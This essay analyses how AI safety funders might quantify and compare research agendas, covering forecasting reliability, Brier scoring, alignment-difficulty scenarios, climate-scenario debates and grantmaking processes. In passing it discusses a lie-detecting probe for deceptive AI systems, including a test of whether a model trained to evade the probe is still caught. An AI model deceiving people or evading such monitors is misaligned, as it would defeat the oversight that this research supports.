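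That leaves judgement, and judgements vary widely. In a 2022 tournament, AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another about the risk of extinction from AI by 2100, but few changed their minds. The median expert put the risk at 3% and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero.

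Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record can't show who is right either. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, but one of them never gives a forecast below 1%, even when the truth is one in a million. It would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the more accurate forecaster had the better Brier score.

The trillion figure assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, their scores would differ only on events with a true probability below 1%, and about 100,000 questions would be enough. But the Good Judgment Project's four-year tournament had only 380, so the objection still holds.

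Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who worry about AI are more likely to join the field or take up forecasting, and some scoring rules penalize forecasters much more for underestimating a rare event than for overestimating it. They leave aside reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, because governments would use high estimates to justify restricting people's freedom.

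These arguments apply more to some of the funder's four factors than to others. She could find a reference class for adoption by listing the safety methods published in the past five years and counting how many a leading developer now uses. She could also count how often a method that works on one generation of models works on the next, although the systems that could cause a catastrophe might be quite different from those models. It is harder to judge whether another team would have produced the probe, but researchers often make the same discovery at about the same time.

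The objection is strongest for the last factor, the cut in risk, because there are no past cases to count. A reader adds in a comment below the essay that companies make their systems more controllable partly because customers want products that do as they are told. This makes it hard to say what the risk would be without safety research, and therefore how much the research cuts it.

### What a rough number can decide

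Narayanan and Kapoor limit their argument to public policy, where a government owes people an explanation for restricting what they do. They accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers. A foundation choosing between grants doesn't need to justify its choice to every reasonable citizen, but it still needs to avoid misleading itself about how reliable a forecast is.

Carlsmith replies to people who distrust all such forecasts that our actions often amount to bets about the future, even if we never state a probability. Suppose the detector group asks for $2 million, and the funder values a cut of one percentage point in risk at $100 million. If she refuses because the effect is too small, she is acting as if the effect were below 0.02 points.

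This seems right, but it doesn't make her position well founded, because having to act on a guess doesn't turn it into evidence. Having to act does mean that sceptics need reasons too. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, and another reader asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk reliably.

Another reply is that an honest forecaster can give a range, which is sometimes enough for a decision. If the group asked for only $500,000, the grant would break even if it cut the risk by 0.005 points. The funder's lowest estimate is 0.006, so she could approve it without choosing a number within her range. If the group asked for $100 million, the grant would have to cut the risk by a whole point, and she should refuse because her highest estimate is 0.84. At $2 million, the break-even point of 0.02 is inside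 her range, so she has to decide how likely the low values are. Only three of the 16 combinations fall below it, which favours the grant if she hasn't left out any harmful effects.

The ends of a range are guesses too. Carlsmith's range of 1 to 40% was wide enough to look cautious, but Soares's estimates were far outside it. A range from one person shows only what they find plausible, so the funder should also ask people who disagree with them.

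The last factor matters less when she compares two agendas with the same aim. If both would catch the same deceptive systems, the cut in risk is about the same for each, and she can rank them by the other three factors. She would still need the last factor to compare either one with an agenda on biological weapons.

### Three forecasts for the detector agenda

An agenda's intermediate results are easier to forecast than its effect on risk. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, a report for the charity adviser SoGive, compares ways to judge the cost-effectiveness of such interventions. It rates randomised trials as impossible and gives only a "maybe" to estimating the reduction in risk directly, but recommends estimating intermediate outputs.

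Narayanan and Kapoor also prefer forecasts of milestones, but they warn that a precise milestone can still mean little. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the combined forecast gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with that forecast, but the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams, which they think is weak evidence of whether AI can do people's jobs.

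The detector group could make three forecasts, each with a date and a pass mark, and name an outside judge in advance:

1. By 30 June 2027, the probe catches at least 90% of deliberate lies in a test that outsiders have written and kept secret, and flags no more than 1% of honest answers (60%).
2. By 31 December 2027, Anthropic, Google or OpenAI says publicly that it has run the group's probe on its own AI agents for at least three months (35%).
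3. By 30 June 2028, after another team has spent a month training a new model to evade the probe, it still catches at least 80% of lies and flags no more than 1% of honest answers (25%).

If only the first comes true, the group's Brier score is 0.115, well below the 0.25 it would get by answering 50% each time. Three forecasts are too few to distinguish skill from luck, but a group that made ten a year would gradually build a useful record.

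The group can score well even when the results are bad for its agenda. If the probe fails all three tests, the group still scores 0.18, because it never gave any of them a high probability. If the probe passes all three, the group gets a poor score of 0.38, even though this is the best possible result for the agenda. The funder should use the scores to decide how far to trust the group's next forecasts, and the test results to update her own estimate of the agenda's effect.

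Suppose the probe passes all three, and she raises her estimate that the method works to 80% and that developers adopt it to 90%. With her middle figures for the other two factors, the expected cut rises from 0.12 to 0.58 points. With her full ranges for those factors, it falls between 0.14 and 1.7 points. The highest figure is now 12 times the lowest, down from 140 times.

Even 80% may be too high, because a month of training against the probe only partly imitates a system that tries to evade it for its own reasons. The group could reduce the uncertainty about the third factor by also forecasting whether another team will publish an equally good probe by the end of 2027. It has no comparable test for the cut in risk, because most people would expect a year to pass without a catastrophe whether or not the probe existed.

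## When do scenarios serve better than a single probability?

How much a safety method would cut the risk of catastrophe depends largely on how hard alignment turns out to be. That reduction in risk is the factor in the funder's formula that nobody can test. A group can address this uncertainty with scenario-based reporting, describing several possible futures and estimating what its agenda would achieve in each, with or without a probability for each future. Scenarios are most useful when an agenda would achieve far more in some futures than in others, and when people who disagree about which future is coming can agree on what the agenda would do in each. But most choices between agendas still depend on how likely the futures are.

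People who prefer to leave out probabilities usually appeal to deep uncertainty. The IPCC (2007) uses this term for cases where the models of a system, the values in them and the interactions between its parts are unknown or contested. A casino knows the odds of each roulette result, but nobody has odds like that for alignment. In their work on AI policy, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) don't try to predict a single outcome and instead describe five futures, including one in which AI's abilities level off and one in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves.

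### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) sets out three scenarios for how difficult alignment is. In the optimistic scenario, existing training techniques are largely sufficient, so a safety failure is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In the intermediate scenario, a catastrophe is "possible or even plausible", but enough focused work can prevent it. In the pessimistic scenario, people cannot control a system that is broadly more capable than they are, so they should not build one.

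The same research would have a different purpose in each scenario. Suppose Anthropic developed a good test of whether an AI system is safe. In the optimistic scenario, the test would confirm that Anthropic's models were safe. In the pessimistic scenario, it would help convince governments that the models were unsafe, and Anthropic's job would be to raise the alarm. A single probability of success would hide this difference in what success means.

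Anthropic gives no probabilities for the three scenarios and says only that a wide range is plausible. It hopes to make the largest difference in the intermediate ones, where it expects safety research to matter most. This focus is sensible as long as the intermediate scenarios aren't very unlikely, so the company relies on at least a rough, unstated probability.

The boundaries between scenarios are also vague. Anthropic mentions "medium-easy", "medium-hard" and "near-pessimistic" cases, and two readers could easily classify the same future differently. A more serious problem is that the most pessimistic futures might look like optimistic ones until somebody builds a very powerful system. Anthropic therefore wants to act as if it may be in a pessimistic scenario until it has sufficient evidence that it isn't.

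A 2025 essay on Anthropic's alignment blog describes auditing a model during training, then rewinding and trying again if the audit finds signs of misalignment. If the attempts keep failing in consistent ways, the essay says, the team should change its plans and explain why alignment doesn't seem tractable. This is close to a rule for concluding that the pessimistic scenario is true, and a group could make it checkable by setting the number of failed attempts in advance.

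In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), adapted from an internal Anthropic document, Evan Hubinger considers most current models pretty well aligned but is still very worried about future ones. These views are compatible if alignment can look easy at first even when it is hard. He illustrates the problem with Chris Olah's graph "How Hard Is AI Safety?", which shows three distributions. Even a rough distribution is more informative than a list of scenarios, because it shows which levels of difficulty someone considers most likely.

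### Two agendas in three worlds

Suppose a funder can afford only one of two agendas. The training agenda would improve methods for making models do what their developers intend. The shutdown agenda would prepare developers and governments to switch off a dangerous system quickly, whatever made it dangerous. The table gives invented estimates of how many percentage points each agenda would cut from the probability of catastrophe, allowing for the chance that the agenda fails.

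| | Alignment is easy | Intermediate | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training agenda | 0.1 | 2 | 0 |
| Shutdown agenda | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The shutdown agenda is worth 0.5 points whatever the probabilities are. The value of the training agenda depends on how much weight, meaning probability, she gives each world. If the hard world has a weight of 30% and the intermediate world a weight of *m*, the easy world has the remaining 0.7 − *m*, and the training agenda is worth

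0.1 × (0.7 − *m*) + 2 × *m* = 0.07 + 1.9*m* points.

This passes 0.5 when *m* is about 23%, so the funder only needs to judge whether the probability of the intermediate world is above or below that.

The funder hardly needs to know how likely the hard world is. The threshold would be 21% if that world had zero probability, and it never rises above 25%. An optimist who gives the three worlds probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% values the training agenda at 0.66 points, while a pessimist who gives them 10%, 30% and 60% values it at 0.61. They should fund the same agenda even though they disagree about how hard alignment is.

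If the intermediate world's weight is exactly at the threshold, both agendas cut the risk by 0.5 points on average, but the training agenda has a 77% chance of achieving almost nothing. A funder who saw only the averages would think the agendas interchangeable. She also couldn't recalculate the averages if she disagreed with the group about the weights.

The funder can also use the table to estimate the value of learning which world she is in before making the grant. With weights of 30%, 40% and 30% on the easy, intermediate and hard worlds, the training agenda averages 0.83 points. If she knew which world she was in, she would choose the shutdown agenda in the easy and hard worlds and the training agenda in the intermediate one, for an average of 1.1 points. At $100 million a point, the extra 0.27 points would be worth $27 million. The information would be worth much less if hard worlds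 really do look easy until it is too late.

Without weights, however, the table can't settle a disagreement about how likely the intermediate world is. A funder who gives it a 15% probability should choose the shutdown agenda, and one who gives it 40% should choose the training agenda. The entries could also be wrong. For example, the shutdown agenda can cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points in the easy world only if the risk there is at least 0.5%. In Anthropic's optimistic scenario the risk might be lower than that, unless we also count catastrophes caused by misuse.

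### Choosing without weights

Robert Lempert of the RAND Corporation and his colleagues have developed a method called robust decision making for cases where people can't agree on weights. Analysts test each option against many possible futures, often with a computer model, and look for the conditions in which it fails. They then revise the options until one does acceptably across as many futures as possible. Gambhir and Lempert recommend this kind of analysis for electricity decarbonisation plans, which a pandemic, a financial crisis or a war could disrupt.

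If the funder accepts any cut of at least 0.3 points, she should choose the shutdown agenda, because it achieves this in all three worlds and the training agenda does so in only one. Another common rule is to choose the option whose greatest regret is smallest. Regret is how far an option falls short of the best one in a given world. The training agenda's greatest regret is 0.5 points, in the hard world, while the shutdown agenda's is 1.5 points, in the intermediate world, so under this rule she should choose the training agenda.

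So the funder can avoid choosing weights, but her choice of rule then determines her decision. This doesn't seem like much of an improvement. With weights, she can at least ask other people whether 20% is too low for the intermediate world, but it is hard to know what would count as evidence for one rule over the other.

Robustness makes most sense when a failure in any plausible future would be intolerable, as with a power grid. But a research funder who makes many grants can accept that most of them achieve little, as long as her grants together cover the different worlds. If she split her money equally between the two agendas, and each achieved half as much with half the money, she would get 0.3, 1.25 and 0.25 points in the three worlds. Her average would be lower than if she gave everything to the agenda with the higher average. However, each agenda's first dollars quite likely achieve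 more than its last, which could make splitting the better choice.

Thinking about several futures can improve a plan. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* argues that most plans follow a single path in which each step depends on a condition, so the whole plan fails if any condition is false. Google's April 2025 plan has this problem, even though the post rates it the best from any leading AI company. A group could write down, for each condition, what it would do if that condition turned out to be false.

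Some options also make it easier to change course later. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* compares cooperation between countries, a race by one country for a decisive advantage, and a global moratorium. A government that starts by cooperating can still switch to either of the others, but starting with a race would make switching far harder because it would undermine other countries' willingness to cooperate. This is a good reason to lean towards cooperation when the weights are uncertain, though another option could outweigh it by doing much better in one likely future.

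### The climate scenarios of 2000

Climate scientists have argued over whether scenarios need probabilities. In 2000 the IPCC published 40 scenarios of twenty-first-century greenhouse gas emissions, produced with six computer models, and declined to call any the most likely. It considered scenarios suitable for complex systems that are inherently unpredictable or scientifically very uncertain.

In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001), the climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected and called for an assessment of how likely the outcomes were. The IPCC later summarised this side of the dispute as arguing that if experts don't assign probabilities, decision-makers will inevitably do so themselves, without the techniques experts use to control well-known biases. Two months after Schneider's paper, Grubler and Nakicenovic replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001)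 that scientists should research all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which is most likely.

Two weeks after that reply, two climate scientists published a probability distribution for future warming. They needed probabilities for the emissions scenarios and the IPCC had given none, so they assumed that 35 of the scenarios were equally likely. Schneider had correctly predicted that someone would supply the missing probabilities.

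Equal weights are less neutral than they sound, because they depend on how the future is divided into scenarios. With three equally likely worlds, the intermediate one gets 33%, and the funder chooses the training agenda. If someone splits the easy and hard worlds into two each, the intermediate world, now one of five, gets 20%, and she chooses the shutdown agenda, even though nobody has learned anything new about alignment.

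Another mistake is to treat one scenario as the forecast. This happened to RCP8.5, a later scenario in which carbon dioxide emissions triple by 2100. *On the death of RCP8.5* (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, May 2026) recounts that the scenario's creators meant it as a worst case, near the 90th percentile of scenarios without new climate policy. Many people still came to call it "business as usual", partly because the energy modellers who wrote the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them communicated badly.

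Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions*, asked people to stop treating the worst case as the most likely outcome. The climate scientist Michael Mann objected the same day in *The STORY about the ‘business as usual’ story is misleading* (2020), linking their commentary to an earlier article Hausfather had written for the Breakthrough Institute. Ted Nordhaus, the institute's founder, had relied on that article in a Wall Street Journal opinion piece dismissing the need for rapid emissions cuts. Worry about such use is understandable, but it doesn't make the worst case more likely. A University of Hamburg blog reports that by 2022 the IPCC agreed that scenarios like RCP8.5 were useful for exploring extreme risks but were not typical business-as-usual projections.

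The scenarios for the next IPCC report no longer include RCP8.5, which their designers consider implausible. President Trump responded that the UN's climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" RCP8.5 was hard to prove wrong because nobody had given it a probability, but the public had heard it described as a forecast for years.

Using a worst-case scenario as the baseline also distorts estimates of progress. The new medium scenario leads to about 2.8°C of warming by 2100. Policy and technology have prevented 1.7°C of warming if the baseline is RCP8.5, but only about 0.7°C if it is the average of the scenarios without new policy, which Hausfather and colleagues consider much easier to justify. An alignment group could similarly more than double the apparent effect of its agenda by comparing the future it expects with the agenda to the worst future it can imagine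 without the agenda.

Climate scientists give probabilities within each scenario. Under the medium scenario, there is about a 2% chance of at least 4°C of warming, and 90% of the model runs fall between 2.1 and 3.7°C. They leave out only the probability of the scenario itself, which depends on what governments and companies decide to do. This approach suits Anthropic's scenarios less well, because the difficulty of alignment doesn't depend on anyone's decisions.

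### Why detailed futures seem likely

A vivid scenario can also make a future seem more probable than it is. In the early 1980s, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. The second group gave the higher probability, even though adding an event to a story can't make it more likely. The invasion made the suspension easier to imagine by giving it a cause.

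Describing several possible futures can inflate the probabilities people give to all of them. Philip Tetlock collected political forecasts from experts for almost 20 years. As Collins explains in *Expert Political Judgment*, the experts usually divided ten points among three possible outcomes, so their probabilities had to add up to 100%. When Tetlock had them work through detailed scenarios, the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%. The open-minded experts, who were generally better forecasters, were the most susceptible to this effect.

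An alignment group that assessed its scenarios one at a time might give the easy world 40%, the intermediate world 50% and the hard world 40%, which add up to 130%. Scaling them down to total 100% gives 31%, 38% and 31%, but the group should also ask whether one story persuaded it more than the others. Scenario exercises can still help people who are too sure of one future, since some of the probability the exercises add to other futures may correct that overconfidence.

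### Futures that depend on politics

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, is a detailed scenario of this kind. It describes year by year how the United States and China agree to slow AI development, which delays superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement calls the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction". As Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, its authors also describe four alternatives:

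- **Plan B:** sabotage rival projects to gain time.
- **Plan C:** use the leading developers' head start for safety work.
- **Plan D:** race to superintelligence.
- **Plan S:** shut development down.

Richard Ngo, who helped critique drafts of the Plan A scenario, complained that readers can't tell which parts the authors are aiming for and which they included for realism. Marius Hobbhahn's first reaction was that too many improbable things had to go right. Mowshowitz replied that any scenario contains unlikely events, and that one without any would be even more unlikely. He is right, and because the exact story has almost no chance of happening, a probability for Plan A has to cover every roughly similar slowdown.

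Timewell, a company that wrote a summary of the scenario, reports the authors' published probabilities as 3 to 15% for Plan A and 25 to 50% for Plan D, the most likely. Another account of their views gives 5 to 20% for Plan A or something like it, and Lawfare mentions that Daniel Kokotajlo, a coauthor, has already changed his estimate. Ryan Greenblatt, another coauthor and one of the most accurate AI forecasters of 2025, thinks Plan A "isn't likely to happen" but is worth pushing for. An unlikely plan can be worth pushing for if it would reduce the risk enough. Kokotajlo has said he would expect roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even with Plan A, but thinks AI systems are more likely than not to turn on people under current conditions.

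Political scenarios matter for technical agendas because they determine how much time researchers have. Suppose a method needs ten years of work and would then have a 60% chance of succeeding. If there is a 10% chance of a slowdown that long, and no chance of success otherwise, the overall chance is 6%. A research group should give both numbers and explain that the 60% depends on the slowdown, because 60% alone leaves out the politics and 6% alone makes the method look much weaker than it is. A funder who thinks such a slowdown has a 30% chance can then work out her own answer, 18%.

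In *Against SURA* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander uses similar plans to argue about where effort should go. He merges them into two, with the shutdown under Plan A and most of the others under Plan C, so the published probabilities don't apply directly to his. Plan C applies if there is no global pause. Safety-minded companies in the lead would stop at the last moment and use their head start, perhaps two or six months, for alignment research with very advanced AI. He thinks people should work hardest for Plan A but prepare Plan C as a backup, and that critics are giving up the backup for an "infinitesimal" increase in the chance of Plan A.

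Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, disagrees. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he describes Plan C as functionally the same as an openly nationalistic race, because in both cases people who consider themselves the good guys accelerate towards dangerous AI. If he is right, preparing for Plan C could make Plan A less likely. The funder's table can't represent this, because it treats the probability of each world as fixed regardless of what she funds.

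To include it, she would have to estimate how each grant changes the probabilities as well as the risk. Suppose Plan A has a 10% chance and would leave a 15% risk of catastrophe, while Plan C has a 90% chance and would leave a 50% risk. If preparing for Plan C reduced the chance of Plan A to 5%, that would raise the total risk by 1.75 percentage points. The preparations would have to cut the risk under Plan C by more than 1.8 points to lower the total.

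## What do funders need to be told, and what do they do with it?

A funder who knows only how likely an agenda is to succeed can easily choose the wrong one. Suppose one group has a radical new approach to alignment. It gives itself a 5% chance of success, and success would cut the risk of catastrophe by 4 percentage points. Another group wants to improve an existing monitoring tool. It gives itself a 50% chance, but success would cut the risk by only 0.1 percentage points.

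New approach: 5% × 4 points = 0.2 points

Monitoring tool: 50% × 0.1 points = 0.05 points

The new approach is worth four times as much on average, but it is "unlikely" to succeed, while the other group could fairly call its project "reasonably likely" to succeed. A funder who ranks applications by these labels will put the two projects in the wrong order.

Cost can change the order again. If the new approach costs $10 million and the tool costs $1 million, the tool cuts the risk by 0.05 points per million dollars and the new approach by 0.02. But the funder may not have to pay for all of the new approach. Perhaps the first $2 million would pay for the most promising experiments, and the other $8 million would achieve much less.

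| Grant | Cut in risk | Cut per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| New approach, first $2 million | 0.12 points | 0.06 points |
| New approach, next $8 million | 0.08 points | 0.01 points |
| Monitoring tool, $1 million | 0.05 points | 0.05 points |

With $3 million, she should fund the tool and the first stage of the new approach, for a total of 0.17 points. If someone else has already promised the new approach $2 million, any money she gave it would go to its second stage, and the tool would be five times as good a use of her money. So she needs to know what a partial grant would achieve and who else is likely to pay, as well as the probability, the size of the benefit and the cost.

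### What funders ask applicants

The main funders' published instructions ask applicants for detailed costs but few other figures. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), issued before the funder became Coefficient Giving, offered roughly $40 million for technical AI safety research. Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest. If staff wanted to know more, they asked for research plans, a timeline, a budget and the organisation's structure. The call doesn't mention a probability of success or an estimate of the effect on risk.

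The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs the Alignment Project with a coalition of companies, charities and other public bodies. Its first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects. According to *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, reviewers in that round judged whether a proposal was relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team was likely to deliver. A feasible proposal has a realistic approach to its goals, and an innovative one goes beyond incremental improvements. These two criteria often conflict. The new approach above would do well on innovation and badly on feasibility, and the guidance doesn't specify how to weigh one against the other.

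The institute pays most projects monthly, after they report on their milestones, and checks at the end whether they achieved the agreed outcomes. It already collects most of what it would need to score forecasts, and would only have to ask applicants for the probability of reaching each milestone.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organises grant rounds for the technology investor Jaan Tallinn, has asked applicants for percentages, but mainly about how they would spend the money. An older form, the *SFF Charity Funding Rolling Application*, asked how confident they were in their spending plan and suggested answers such as "60% sure" of one thing and "80% sure" of another. It asked for one to three sentences on their plan to improve humanity's prospects. A group could therefore say it was 80% sure of hiring two engineers without indicating whether what they built would work.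 More usefully, the form asked what the group would do with about half the money, and which other funders had turned it down.

### Value curves

SFF asks much more of its reviewers, whom it calls recommenders. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes a round that had twelve recommenders, including Nate Soares and Zvi Mowshowitz, and recommended $34.33 million in grants. For each application they assess, recommenders set a marginal utility function, a curve showing how valuable the next dollar would be at each level of funding. They choose the value of the first dollar, the amount at which another dollar would be worth nothing, and the shape of the curve in between. They can adjust their curves after discussing them with one another.

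A computer then simulates giving out the money a little at a time, each time to the application where the next dollar is worth most. Suppose a recommender has $800,000 to allocate and two applications. For A, the value of the next dollar starts at 10 and falls steadily to zero at $1 million. For B, it starts at 6 and falls steadily to zero at $600,000. A gets the first $400,000, which brings the value of its next dollar down to 6. A and B then split the remaining $400,000 equally, so A ends up with $600,000 and B with $200,000, and another dollar to either would be worth 4. Tallinn sets similar curves for how much to rely on each recommender.

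This works very well for deciding where the next dollar should go, and SFF used the curves to do so after its 2025 round. The AI Futures Project had the largest recommendation on SFF's list, about $2 million, but in Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), it would get only $20,000 of another $5 million, or $220,000 of another $15 million. METR, with a recommendation of $548,000, would get $220,000 of the $5 million, or $1.21 million of the $15 million. By the recommenders' own judgement, a donor who copied the original list would have given far too much to the AI Futures Project.

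However, the curves have no units. Multiplying all of a recommender's values by 100 changes none of the grants, so two recommenders could agree on every dollar even if one thinks the grants cut the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point and the other thinks 0.01. A curve also combines the chance of success, the benefit and what other people would do anyway. If two recommenders draw different curves for the detector agenda, the curves alone don't show whether they disagree about the probe or about whether developers would use it. No one can check a curve against what happens later, either. SFF says it generally doesn't track grantees after a grant, so its recommenders probably learn less from their mistakes than they could.

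The Long-Term Future Fund had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million since 2017. To show donors what their money would buy, it published fictionalised versions of applications it had narrowly accepted or rejected, and explained that further donations would pay for projects of similar or slightly lower quality. This is a clever way to explain the effect of extra donations to people who don't like numbers, but donors still have to guess how much good a borderline project does.

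That fund is now closing. *Closing the LTFF*, the 2026 announcement, says that up to three-quarters of the fund's remaining money will be distributed under its managers' oversight, mainly through the first round of Lightcone Commons. This new funding platform also uses SFF's process and expects to distribute $15 million to $25 million in that round. The use of value curves is therefore spreading, even though nobody can score them.

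### Ratings of research directions

Funders also have to choose between areas of research. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call listed 21, with a star beside its favourites and a dagger beside those for which it would have a high bar. Activation monitoring, the area that covers the detector agenda, had neither. "New moonshots for aligning superintelligence" had a dagger, even though Open Philanthropy acknowledged an important possibility that no current approach would be enough. The staff may have thought such proposals very unlikely to work, hard to evaluate, or a poor fit for their expertise. Open Philanthropy acknowledged in the call that the list is biased towards areas its evaluators know. A moonshot applicant could respond to each of these objections differently, but she can't tell from the dagger which one applies.

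In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published *Expert Survey* by O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues. They asked 53 specialists to use five-point scales to rate the importance and tractability of areas of AI reliability and security research from a list of 105. Asking about the two separately is better than asking which areas are "promising", and a survey like this can show which areas specialists think funders neglect.

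But five-point scales can't represent large differences. If both projects succeeded, the new approach would cut the risk by 40 times as much as the monitoring tool, while the highest rating is only five times the lowest. A specialist could sensibly give the new approach 5 for importance and 1 for tractability, and give the tool 2 and 4. Multiplying the ratings gives 5 for the new approach and 8 for the tool, which ranks the tool higher even though the new approach is worth four times as much.

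The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, worked with Metaculus on a trial that comes closer to what a funder needs. Reviewers forecast the probability that a proposal would succeed and, separately, how valuable success would be. If one reviewer gives a project a 5% chance of cutting the risk by 4 points, and another gives it a 40% chance of cutting it by 0.5, both value it at 0.2 points. A funder who saw only that total would miss how much they disagree about the project. A trial like this can test whether reviewers can and will supply such numbers. Finding out whether the numbers lead to better grants would take years, and the funder would also have to support some proposals that reviewers ranked low, to learn what those achieve.

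### Scored forecasts of grants

Open Philanthropy has the best published record of forecasts about grants. When its staff recommend a grant, they can fill in a table of predictions, each with a probability and a date. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, counted 2,850 such predictions across all the funder's areas, including animal welfare and pandemics. Of these, 1,345 were ready for scoring, and staff had marked 743 of those as true or false.

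The forecasts were fairly well calibrated overall, except that only slightly more than half of the predictions made with more than 90% confidence came true. There were eight of these, so "slightly more than half" must mean five. If each had a 95% chance of coming true, and they were independent, five or fewer would come true less than 1% of the time. The overconfidence is therefore probably real, but eight predictions are too few to measure how large it is.

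The average Brier score was 0.217, only a little better than guessing. Poor calibration added very little to the staff's score. Most of it came from low resolution. Resolution measures how well forecasters separate events that happen from those that don't. Because about half of the predictions came true, it could range from 0 to 0.25, and the staff's was 0.037. The three quantities are related approximately as follows.

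0.25 (always answering 50%) − 0.037 (resolution) + 0.004 (calibration error) = 0.217

A funder with these forecasts could trust that events given a 70% chance would happen roughly 70% of the time, but few of the forecasts would be much more informative than a coin toss. This isn't very surprising, because staff produced most of them in seconds or minutes. Prieto wasn't sure that spending more time on each would be worthwhile.

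The record itself may also be unreliable. The person who made a prediction usually scored it too, and could have been generous to themselves in unclear cases. Staff also chose what to predict. Forecasts for more distant dates were about as accurate as the others, which Prieto thinks may be because people avoided long-range questions that looked too hard. So the record doesn't show that an alignment agenda's results are as easy to forecast five years ahead as one.

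Most of his examples are about hiring, outputs and renewals, such as an 80% chance that the funder will want to renew the grant. A renewal shows that the staff are still happy with a project, which is weak evidence that it reduced any risk. A better example is a 75% chance that a trusted expert will consider the work "very good" after two years. An alignment funder could use this for theoretical agendas that have no test to pass, as long as she names the expert in advance and the expert doesn't know the forecast.

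*Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) reports a similar pattern at GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, based on the 198 of its 660 forecasts that had been resolved. Things its researchers thought likely happened slightly less often than they expected, and things they thought unlikely happened slightly more often. Forecasts between 10% and 20% averaged 17%, but 25% of them came true. Like the people running clinical trials, the researchers and their grantees were often too optimistic about timing. GiveWell couldn't score some forecasts. For example, it gave a water treatment programme a 60% chance of reaching a certain cost-effectiveness by April 2023, but hadn't updated its analysis by then.

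Neither review tested whether making forecasts led to better grants. To test this, a funder would have to compare similar grants that staff chose with and without forecasts. Coefficient Giving has become less willing to pay for forecasting research by others. In February 2026, it announced in an update to a request for proposals that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund, though this needn't affect how its own staff assess grants.

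Forecasts of smaller results are especially useful to funders who expect most of their grants to fail. EA Funds, which is launching a successor to the Long-Term Future Fund, expects most grants to return little or nothing and an occasional "home run" to make up for the rest. This strategy is reasonable, but it makes bad judgement hard to notice. If a fund makes 20 independent grants that each have a 5% chance of great success, there is a 36% chance that none of them succeeds. In that case, donors couldn't tell the fund from one whose grants never had any chance. They could tell much sooner if each grant came with forecasts of what it would achieve in its first year.

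### The rewards for exaggeration

Applicants benefit from sounding confident. *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science* (Peng, Qiu and colleagues, PNAS, 2024) analysed tens of thousands of successful and unsuccessful applications to two American government agencies and a Danish foundation. A higher percentage of promotional words in an application was associated with up to double the chance of funding.

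The study also found that applications with more promotional language tended to be more innovative and to lead to research with more citations, so we can't conclude that adding "groundbreaking" to a weak application would double its chances. Perhaps people with better ideas are more enthusiastic, and reviewers are right to give enthusiasm some weight. But once applicants know that enthusiasm helps, those with ordinary ideas have a reason to imitate it, and it becomes less informative. None of the applications was specifically for reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe, where reviewers are even less likely to find out later that they were misled.

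Applicants are still tempted to overstate their confidence when a funder asks for a number. Suppose an applicant thinks his project has a 20% chance of success and knows that the funder rejects anything below 30%. If he is honest, his expected Brier score is 0.16. If he says 35%, it rises to 0.1825. That penalty is small compared with the million dollars he might get. A scoring rule rewards honesty only if the funder ties something valuable to the score, such as a better chance of a future grant, and the applicant expects to apply again.

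If a funder adjusts applicants' confidence figures, it is better to base the adjustment on each applicant's own record, or on the record of similar applicants if there isn't one yet. Lowering all the figures by the same amount, on the assumption that everyone exaggerates, would be unfair to honest applicants, who would soon learn to exaggerate too.

Funders' staff also have incentives to overstate their confidence. An employee who wants to make a grant may give it a high chance of success to persuade her colleagues, which could be one reason Open Philanthropy's predictions above 90% were overconfident.

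### Why the best-looking estimate is usually too high

Even honest estimates will mislead a funder who picks the highest. Suppose she estimates the value of 20 agendas that would all do the same amount of good, and her errors are typically a factor of three in either direction (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale). The agenda at the top of her list will be the one she overestimated most, and it will typically look seven or eight times as good as it is. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse.

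Real agendas do differ in merit, so a high estimate is also some evidence of a good agenda. How much of it to believe depends on how much of the variation between estimates comes from merit and how much from error. On a logarithmic scale, where each step is a factor of ten, the funder should keep only part of the distance between an estimate and the typical value:

share to keep = variance of merit ÷ (variance of merit + variance of error)

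This assumes that merit and error both follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale. If they have equal variance, the share is one half. An agenda that looks ten times as good as a typical one is one step above it on this scale, so she should move it down to half a step, or about 3.2 times the typical value. If her errors have three times the variance of merit, she should keep only a quarter of the step, or about 1.8 times the typical value.

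The 3.2 figure is a median, and the average is somewhat higher because a few agendas may be far better than they look. If merit typically varies by a factor of three, the average is about 4.3 times the typical value. A grant that looked excellent at ten times the typical value might not be justified at either figure.

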